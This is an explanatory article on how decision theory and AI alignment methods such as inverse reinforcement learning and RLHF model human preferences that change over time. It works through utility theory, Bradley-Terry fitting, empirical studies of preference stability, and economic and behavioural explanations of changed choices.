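# Modelling human preferences that change over time

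## Preferences, utility functions and the fixed-agent model

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee, or a job near home above a better-paid one far away. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists build mathematical models of preferences to explain and predict people's choices. Most of these models give each person a single, fixed set of preferences. But people's tastes and aims can change within an hour or over decades, and a smaller body of work is about how models should represent those changes.

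In artificial intelligence, the question arises from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Many alignment methods infer what a person wants from their choices, then train a system to bring it about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critical review of this practice, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that most such methods assume static preferences. Showing where this assumption enters the mathematics requires some terms, first from decision theory and then from machine learning.

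### Preferences and utility

A preference relation records which options in a given set one person finds at least as good as which others. Someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, but not coffee as good as tea, strictly prefers tea. If the comparison holds both ways, the person is indifferent.

Theorists usually impose two conditions on the preference relation. The first, completeness, requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who could rank every pair of dishes on a menu has complete preferences over the menu. Real people often have incomplete preferences, and often lose nothing as a result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a woman who knows that she likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four. Other missing comparisons are harder to make. The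 same entry describes someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

Transitivity, the other condition, requires that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water. Its best-known defence is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, pays again for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. In other cases, transitivity seems too strict. If a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, a person who takes coffee without sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and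 so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and −2, because only their order matters at this stage.

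The sizes of the gaps between utilities start to matter when outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a table at a favourite restaurant is worth 10 to someone, being turned away at the door is worth 0, and a pizzeria that always has room is worth 6. With an even chance of a table, the restaurant has an expected utility of 5, so the pizzeria is the better choice. With a 70% chance, it has an expected utility of 7 and is better than the pizzeria. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble with A and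 C as its possible outcomes is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

All four conditions concern a person's preferences at a single time. Someone could satisfy them today and next year with two different utility functions. So the theorem doesn't support using one function for both dates, and a modeller who wants to do so has to assume separately that the function stays the same.

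### States, actions, policies and rewards

Most behaviour is a run of connected choices, and for this machine learning uses the Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts. A state is the situation at one moment: for a driver, the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. An action is something the driver can do there, such as braking. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function r gives a score to each step. The agent's objective is the expected sum of those scores:

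G = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the states and actions at successive steps, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. (Gleave and Toyer also let the reward depend on the state that follows, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Time enters this set-up through the discount factor and the policy, while the reward function r stays fixed. The discount factor determines how much later rewards count. The policy can also depend on the time step when there is a deadline. A shopper behaves differently ten minutes before closing than at noon, even with the same preferences, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the reward function has changed.

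### The three assumptions

Put together, these pieces give the fixed-agent model, or strict agent model, of a person. It consists of three assumptions:

1. The person has one objective. A single utility or reward function scores everything the person cares about.
2. The objective is constant. The same function applies at every moment the model covers.
3. The person pursues it with at most random error. Better options are likelier choices than worse ones, and the exceptions have no pattern.

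The three assumptions can fail separately. The person stuck between the pyramids and the panda has no single scale, so the first assumption fails. The second fails when what someone wants for its own sake changes. The third fails when people misjudge in a consistent direction, for instance by overrating small probabilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research that finds such patterns. In practice, the second and third assumptions are linked, because a model with a fixed objective can explain a choice that does not fit only as random error.

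The usual formula for random error in a choice between two options is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If tea scores 2 and coffee scores 1, the person picks tea about 73% of the time. If tea scores 3 points more than coffee, that rises to about 95%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every drink doesn't change them.

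With more options, the same idea becomes Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β is a "rationality parameter". If water is added to the menu with utility 0, alongside tea at 2 and coffee at 1, then at β = 1 the three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the person chooses tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%. The odds between tea and coffee are still 73 to 27. At β = 0 the person chooses each drink a third of the time, and at β = 3 they choose tea 95% of the time. Since β and U appear only as a product, choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

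Few people take any of this as literal psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents Bradley-Terry as a tractable way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. It recommends testing a fitted reward model on held-out comparisons and on the behaviour that results, and never reading a raw score as an absolute amount of value.

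### Where the two main methods assume constancy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the version that Gleave and Toyer explain, the behaviour need not be optimal. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, so poor actions count as random mistakes. In its simplest form the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, r = w·φ(s, a). For a driver, φ might hold the speed and the distance to the car in front, and w how much each matters. Because w is assumed to be the same at every step, it comes outside the sum over time, and the expected total reward is w multiplied by the expected discounted total of the features. The algorithm then looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's, and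 the weights that go with it. If a driver tailgated on early trips and hung back on later ones, the totals averaged over trips would be the same as if the order had been reversed. Weights that varied from trip to trip would not factor out, and these averages would no longer be enough to infer them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses stated comparisons instead of demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks. Three processes run at the same time: an agent acts in a simulated world or a video game, a person picks the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, and a reward model adjusts its scores to fit those choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent trains to earn a high score from the reward model. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched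 ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

In that paper the reward is a function of an observation and an action, with no argument for time. Training minimises a sum over all the comparisons in the database, and each term has the same form whether the person made the comparison in the first minute or the fifth hour, so shuffling the database would not change the best-fitting reward. Christiano and colleagues do warn that the learned reward may be "non-stationary", but they mean that the estimate changes as labels come in, not that the underlying preferences change. In the Atari experiments they trained on only the latest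 3,000 labels because new labels can represent a shift in distribution. One would expect such a shift when the agent keeps improving and its clips keep changing, and nothing in the paper suggests that the raters had changed their minds.

Language-model developers adopted the same formula. In February 2026, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* described a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons as the default approach, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* described it as the standard one. Lambert, who wrote a textbook on the method, is uneasy about the fit. *The Nature of Preferences* points out that reinforcement learning grew up around stable reward functions, while human preferences drift with experience. Even a single labelling session may shift the labeller's preferences, although the mathematics treats each answer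 as independent. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it reasonable to assume static preferences when a system deals with someone only briefly, but object to the assumption for an assistant meant to serve a person over years.

### Why anyone wants a compact objective

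One could avoid all these assumptions by storing only what people chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a version of this, a bare list of comparisons between possible histories of the world. Such a list could express almost any preferences, but it would be enormous and give little or no guidance in situations it doesn't include.

A reward function is short, and it is attractive because it applies beyond the data it was learned from. A record of where a driver brakes in one town is of little use in another, but the driver's trade-off between speed and safety applies in both. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A system that copies people can at best match them. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the more ambitious proposal of learning a utility function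 for what humans care about, so that a more capable system could pursue it better than they can.

The data do not guarantee any of this. Gleave and Toyer stress that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of the differences are harmless, such as doubling every reward, but others change the best policy in states that the demonstrator never entered, which is where the prediction was needed. Nobody has observed next year either, and applying today's reward function to it also assumes that the person will still have that reward function. A commenter on Shah's post argued that someone given different life experiences would be a different person with different values. Shah replied that, if so, this was a problem for any framework in which an AI optimises some expected utility, and suggested starting from the present person, memories included. This leaves open what to do as the person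 keeps changing.

### Derived change, fundamental change, and what is neither

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of preference change. In a derived preference change, new information changes what someone wants, but what she wants for its own sake stays the same. For example, someone who can have either of two lottery tickets may not care which she gets. If she then learns that the left-hand ticket has the winning number, she will strongly prefer it, although she wanted to win all along. In a fundamental preference change, what someone wants for its own sake changes. If she stopped caring about money, her interest in the left-hand ticket would fade too, although she had learned nothing new about it.

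In the expected-utility formula, derived change alters the probabilities and fundamental change alters the utilities. The fixed-agent model can represent derived change if it includes the person's beliefs, but many reward models leave beliefs out. If a labeller learns that a chatbot's confident answer was false and now prefers the other answer, the false answer's score in such a model has to change, even though the labeller always valued accuracy.

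A change in preference can be fundamental even when new information causes it. For example, news of a death can make a sociable person lose interest in parties. The news caused the change but gave the person no reason to think parties are worse than they were, so the change is fundamental.

Everyday fluctuations belong to neither kind. After four slices of pizza, most people do not want a fifth, but by the next evening they want pizza again. Their liking for pizza when hungry has not changed, so a modeller can keep the reward function constant and include hunger in the state. The state can also include a bad mood that makes every invitation unwelcome until it lifts, if the mood can be detected. Errors differ from these fluctuations because a labeller who clicks on the wrong clip wanted the other one at that moment. The random term in the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for such errors.

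These cases are easier to separate in principle than from a record of choices. A week of refused invitations could come from a mood or from a lasting change, and the modeller needs data from later weeks to tell which. The distinction also depends on what the modeller includes in the state, and some economists have tried to define it so that no change counts as fundamental.

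## What the fixed-agent model does when preferences change

A fixed-agent model that leaves out the cause of a preference change treats the change the same way whether it is derived or fundamental. Suppose Ana eats at the same canteen every working day and chooses between a salad and a burger. On the first 50 days she picks the salad 45 times (90%). Then her taste changes, and on the next 50 days she picks it 10 times (20%). An assistant that will order for her from day 101 fits a Bradley-Terry model to all 100 days of choices, with one score for each dish.

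With only two options, the best fit is the one whose predicted probability matches the overall share of salads, 55 in 100. The score gap that goes with 55% is

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

in favour of the salad. The true gap was ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 in the first period and ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 in the second, where the minus sign means that the burger was ahead. So the fitted model describes someone with a faint liking for salad. Ana never was that person. She had a strong preference for salad, and now she has a fairly strong one for burgers.

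Log loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If Ana goes on choosing salad 20% of the time, the model's log loss on the coming days is

−(0.2 · ln 0.55 + 0.8 · ln 0.45) = 0.76

Giving each dish a 50% chance scores 0.69, and a forecaster who knew the true rate would score 0.50. The assistant would do better with no data at all. If it orders Ana's supposed favourite every day, on four days out of five she gets the dish she would not have picked.

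The order of Ana's choices doesn't affect the fit. The model has a single fixed gap between the dishes and an error term, so it can only account for a change in the gap as error. The gap of 0.20 could mean a mild preference for salad or a strong one in a careless chooser, but neither describes Ana, whose preference changed.

More data from before the change makes the model's predictions worse. If Ana had eaten salad at the 90% rate for 450 days before her 50 days at 20%, the pooled rate would be 83%, and the log loss on the coming days would rise to 1.45. The usual 95% confidence interval would also narrow, from 45–65% with the original 100 days to 80–86% with 500. That interval allows for sampling error but assumes a constant rate, so it narrows even as the estimate moves further from Ana's current rate. New data does eventually correct the model. With 50 old days on record, Ana has to eat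 at her new rate for 67 days before the model predicts that she is more likely to choose the burger. With 450 old days, it takes 600.

Developers commonly test a model on a random sample of held-out data, which would not reveal any of this. If the sample is a fifth of Ana's 100 days, the expected log loss is 0.69. This equals the loss implied by the model's own probabilities, so Ana just looks hard to predict. Fitting the two halves of the record separately would lower the loss to 0.41.

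### A test with kidney patients

The example fixes Ana's true rates in advance. We can't observe real people's true rates, and someone who answers the same question differently the second time may have changed her mind or made a mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studies both possibilities using the kind of paired comparison that AI alignment relies on.

In the study, laypeople chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, hours of work possible after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the body would reject the organ. Of the 1,410 people who took part, many dropped out or failed attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at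 least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The average gap between sessions was 45 hours, and people who completed all five took about 201 hours, or just over eight days.

Six of the comparisons recurred twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven of the eight features favoured one patient. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

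For each repeated case, "response stability" is the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient she chose more often, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice, with more differing in the harder cases.

Like the fit to Ana's lunches, this measure doesn't depend on the order of the choices. A participant who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times has a stability of 0.5, and so does one who alternated between them. The score also pools repeats a few minutes apart with repeats a week apart. A reversal within one sitting is more likely to be a slip than a change of mind, so counting those reversals separately would have given some idea of the amount of random error.

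Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind the answers. For each participant and session, they fitted a logistic model to the 60 answers, with a weight for each feature. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions agreed, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

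If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Either measure can show a change when the other does not. Someone who always weighs the features the same way can still answer a close case differently from one time to the next, without any change in the model. She may also come to care more about waiting time without changing her answer to any of the six repeated cases.

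Models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Each model is based on only 60 answers, so some disagreement would appear even if a person's preferences never changed. But that kind of disagreement should be no greater after eight days than after two, so the decline in agreement over time, though small, is better evidence that preferences changed than the disagreement itself.

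The researchers then split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
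| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and shifted the weights between them |

A split at the median puts about half the participants on the unstable side whatever they do, so the group sizes do not measure how common instability is. The measure of shifting weights in the last group is a running total of squared changes from one session to the next. It can only go up, and errors in estimating the weights make it rise faster, so its correlation of 0.74 with session number is partly an artefact.

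Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on answers they had held back. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap, 5 points, but made more errors than the Bradley-Terry network in every group.

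On its own, that result could be noise, since erratic people are hard to predict at any time. A better test is to train on one session and predict the later ones. For participants unstable on both measures, errors rose with the number of comparisons since training when the model was trained on session one, three or four. For session two, the trend just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). For models trained on the first session, a regression in the appendix estimates an initial error rate of about 24% for this group and 14% for people stable on both measures. By the end of the fifth session, the unstable group's errors had risen by at most about seven percentage points. Constant noise would make predictions equally bad however many comparisons had passed since training, so this rise is the clearest sign in the study that preferences changed.

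It is much harder to tell what changed. People who came to rely on a single feature may have been tired and cutting corners, or they may have worked out, over some 300 comparisons, what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues discuss both explanations. A developer should discount the later answers if the cause was fatigue, but prefer them if it was reflection. Learning about the task, or a consistent bias, could also produce a similar pattern of answers. The researchers see this ambiguity as a basic limit of learning from choices, which come without reasons. They did ask participants to explain their strategy, but only after the fifth session, so there are no earlier explanations for comparison.

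The paper also argues that the changed answers were more than "random noise", since people changed more often on cases they found difficult. This argument is less convincing because the fixed-agent model predicts the same pattern. The paper measures difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are, and a Bradley-Terry chooser whose preferences never change is also least consistent when the scores are close. She picks the lower-scoring option 10% of the time when the gap is 2.20 and 45% of the time when it is 0.20.

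### Change over years

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. In seven survey waves, participants reported how much they cared about nine values, including security, power and self-direction. The researchers checked whether people who ranked high on a value in one wave still did so in another. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years.

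Most of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1 had therefore occurred within three years, and the following decade added little. Slow drift alone would not produce that pattern, so much of the early drop probably comes from noisy answers and passing moods. If answers to such a questionnaire would correlate at no more than 0.53 even for people who haven't changed, the underlying correlation over 12 years is about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people do change a little between consecutive waves.

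Values were less stable among younger people. The 12-year correlation was 0.47 for baby boomers but 0.34 for Millennials, who came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. Similarly, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that all the values they studied kept changing until about age 40. They used two German panels, one following 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and the other following 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years.

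With three interviews per person, researchers can separate lasting change from wobble more directly. Suppose someone agrees with a statement in 2006 and disagrees in 2008. If she changed her mind, her 2008 answer is the better guide to what she will say in 2010. If she has a settled opinion and her answers vary around it, the 2006 answer is just as good a guide. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into an equation:

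expected third answer = α + β · [φ · (second answer) + (1 − φ) · (first answer)]

Here α is a constant. β, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter, is near 0 for random answers and near 1 for very consistent ones. The weight φ is 0.5 if opinions are settled and moves towards 1 if changes persist.

They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels that each covered four years between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change they saw did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour, such as church attendance, than in private attitudes. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different statistical method on more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most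 answers reflect settled dispositions.

This supports the fixed-agent model, which assumes a settled opinion with random variation around it. A modeller who treated every new answer as a new preference would mostly be fitting noise. But errors in the answers bias φ towards 0.5, and a shift that moves everyone in the same direction is absorbed by α. Four years is also a short window. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that the case for stability rests on short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer panels that people change after major life transitions.

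How much noise there is depends on what researchers measure. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It averaged 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for choice tasks, such as picking between lotteries. Reward learning also tends to rely on choices in set tasks. If those choices are nearly as noisy as lottery choices, a developer can learn very little from seeing someone reverse a choice once.

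### Whether people see it coming

People tend to underestimate how much they will change, so a modeller can't simply ask them. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, how much they would change over the next, or both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on. This illusion also led people to overpay for future opportunities to enjoy their current tastes.

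This well-known finding has some weaknesses. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) points out that the research compared predictions with people's memories of change and never measured how much anyone had actually changed. The gap could come from exaggerated memories as easily as from poor forecasts. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in an objection reported by the writer Berreby, raised a logical problem. If each of five tastes has a 30% chance of changing in the next decade, the best guess for each is "no change", yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So someone who expects to change but cannot say which taste will change is not making a mistake. By Ellenberg's count, only one of the studies in the original paper, on personality, compared like with like.

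People who report more change in their past than they expect in their future may be partly right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years, and expected no further change in either trait. That is roughly how these traits develop on average.

A better design records people's predictions and later compares them with what happened. Rozin (2009), in *Time management*, described a study with Karlene Hanko in which people tried two new foods and two new body products for a week. They were very poor at predicting how their liking would change, as Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell had found earlier. But people can predict poorly without expecting too little change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026)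 provides more direct evidence of underestimation. When 887 Americans were asked how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, they placed personality traits near the bottom. Panel data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, self-esteem and income, and often more. The Americans were judging people in general, however, and might predict their own futures better or worse.

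So the size of the illusion is uncertain and may be smaller than the 2013 paper suggests. But a user's assurance that her tastes won't change is weak evidence that they won't.

### When a fixed model is good enough

The fixed-agent model is still useful when preferences change little. Over a single labelling session, or a few days, most people's preferences probably change less than their answers vary at random, and pooling the answers is the right way to average out that variation. The same is true of middle-aged people's settled opinions over a few years. The model is riskier for young adults, for people going through a major life transition, and for assistants that keep one profile of a user for a decade.

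How much drift is tolerable also depends on the amount of data. Suppose Ana's rate had slipped only from 90% to 85%. The pooled estimate would centre on 87.5%, which is 2.5 points too high, and with sampling error it would typically miss by about 4 points. An estimate from the latest 50 days alone has no such bias, but it uses half the data and would typically miss by 5. The fixed model is therefore more accurate here, and it remains so until the drop reaches about 8 or 9 points. With 500 days in each period instead of 50, sampling error is smaller, and a drop of about 2 points is enough to make the pooled estimate less accurate than the recent one. Methods that discount old data gradually are a compromise between keeping all of it and dropping it.

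A developer rarely knows in advance how much preferences will drift, but can test for drift by training a model on early data and measuring its errors on successively later batches, as Keswani and colleagues did with their sessions. If the errors stay steady, a fixed model is probably safe for about as long as the test lasted, but steady errors over eight days don't guarantee that the model will still be accurate next year.

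## Explaining changed choices with one unchanging objective

A fixed-agent model can fit Ana's lunches badly even if her preferences never changed, because it may have assigned scores to the wrong things. What she ultimately wants from lunch could have stayed the same while something else changed her order. This is the main defence of a fixed objective, and it has four versions.

| Explanation | What stays fixed | What varies | Why Ana switched to burgers |
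|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated capital | Tastes for basic goods, such as pleasure or status | Skills, past consumption, prices, incomes | After so many salads, a salad gives her less pleasure |
| Systematic bias | The value of each outcome | How near the outcome is | The grill is now by the door, and she gives in to the smell |
| Learning | The true reward of each option | Her estimate of that reward | She tried a burger and found out that she likes burgers more |
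| Finer description | One utility function over dated outcomes or whole histories | The date or the history | All along, she wanted mostly salads up to day 50 and mostly burgers from day 51 |

An assistant that orders for Ana would act differently under each explanation. If she has discovered that she likes burgers, it should order burgers. If she keeps giving in to a smell, she may want it to order the salad before she reaches the door.

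### Stable tastes and accumulated capital

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed the boldest version in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which is that economists should treat tastes as constant over time and much the same in everyone. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". They gave it a new reading, that nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

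The proposal depends on a change in what the utility function scores. In the usual theory, people get utility from the things they buy. Stigler and Becker's households get it from "commodities", such as music appreciation or social distinction, which they produce for themselves:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

The function U never changes. But each commodity Z has a "shadow price", the money and time needed to produce one more unit, which can change while shop prices stay the same. An apparent change of taste is then explained as a response to a change in shadow prices.

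Their first case is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Stigler and Becker explained this by "consumption capital", a stock of skill that grows with listening. Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, and an hour of either person's time is worth $30. A unit costs the novice $30 and the experienced listener $10, so the experienced listener consumes more of it, although both have the same tastes. (The full formula also credits each hour with the value of the skill that it builds for later.)

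With heroin, the capital shrinks. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it makes later euphoria more expensive. Suppose a $20 dose at first produces ten units of euphoria, at $2 each, and a year later only five, at $4 each. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight now needs 1.6 doses instead of one, while a user who cuts back to four needs only 0.8. So heroin use grows when demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that total spending rises with the price. Stigler and Becker therefore argued that inelastic demand makes heroin addictive, reversing the usual claim that addiction makes demand inelastic.

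"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains fashion by people's desire for social distinction. A person's distinction is R = D + h, where D comes from her social environment and h from her own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so when her colleagues buy new coats, her D falls. If it drops from 6 to 3, she has to raise h from 4 to 7 to bring R back to 10, and buying a new coat herself is one way to do that. She may not like the new cut any more than the old one.

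These explanations make predictions that could turn out false, so they do more than rename taste change. Taxes should barely reduce heavy users' consumption of a harmfully addictive good, but should greatly reduce consumption of a beneficially addictive one. Fashion should concentrate on goods that are visible and don't last long, so it should affect furniture more than housing, and car pistons not at all. Stigler and Becker wrote that appeals to changing tastes had been "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". They admitted that no one could prove their own thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained.

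Stable preferences help economists predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do, so the researchers estimated Danes' preferences about cars and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, with a higher one on fuel, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The simulation is informative only if Danes would want the same things from a car after the reform as before it.

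### Systematic bias

Stigler and Becker assumed that people plan well. They even held that stable preferences, applied consistently, leave no room for caring less about something because it lies in the future. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the stable utilities but let people plan badly, in two ways: they can have false beliefs, and they can discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay d by

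1 / (1 + k·d)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. Take k = 1, with delays in days. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the person compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. If she can change her mind, she will. The two options are equally attractive when the $100 is nine days away, and after that she wants the smaller sum.

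The standard model's discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal. The choice is between 100 and 110·γ both when the payments are near and when they are a month off, because discounting over the extra 30 days multiplies both values by the same amount. In the hyperbolic model, the utility of a dollar and the value of k are the same every day, and only the delay changes.

Evans and colleagues applied this to people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up there instead. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 when she eats it and −6 one step later, while the café meal is worth 2 and then 6. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five. With k = 1, the doughnut is then worth 0.80 to her and the café meal 1.19, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is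 worth 5.00 and the café meal, still two steps away, is worth 2.17, so she goes in.

Alice is "naive" because she plans as if she will value things at the door as she does now. Beth has the same utilities but is "sophisticated" because she foresees what would happen at the door. She takes a seven-step detour to avoid the shop, which makes the café worth 0.92 to her, still more than the doughnut. A fixed-agent model treats both Alice's change of course and Beth's detour as noise.

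To infer preferences, the researchers considered many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discount rate, amount of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or neither). They then calculated how probable each agent was, given the observed walks. In one test, someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking a detour like Beth's to reach the café. Using a model without time inconsistency, the researchers inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

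The researchers also asked people to interpret the walks. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people without this evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, the same order as the model's. In the third, 50 people judged the test with two doughnut visits and one café visit, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

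That last figure is close to the model's 59%, but with 50 people it is also compatible with an even split. The figure still suggests that many people don't simply count choices. None of the experiments shows that the inferences were right, since the walker was fictional and they were judged against other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

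The model also treats the undiscounted utilities as what Alice really wants and the pull of the doughnut as a distortion. Her choices alone do not establish this, and she might say at the door that the earlier plan was the mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this search for a rational chooser underneath the biases, which they call the conventional wisdom of behavioural welfare economics.

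### A person who is still learning

Someone may also choose badly at first because she doesn't yet know what she likes. A new subscriber to a film service might try every genre before settling on thrillers, even though she would have enjoyed thrillers most from the start. This is derived preference change, as in the lottery-ticket example, except that the information is about her own tastes.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer about such a person, called the learner. The true reward function R* stays fixed. The learner sees the reward of each action she takes, while the observer, or "predictor", sees only the actions. The paper studies two kinds of learner.

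A no-regret learner eventually does about as well as if she had known the best option all along. Her regret after T choices is the reward she would have earned by always taking the best option, minus the reward she actually earned. This regret must grow more slowly than T, so that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero. The definition does not specify how she explores.

A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann choice rule, using her current estimate of each reward. Her estimates converge on R* quickly enough that her average error also shrinks to zero. Even then, she sometimes picks worse options, and how often she does so depends on how much worse they are.

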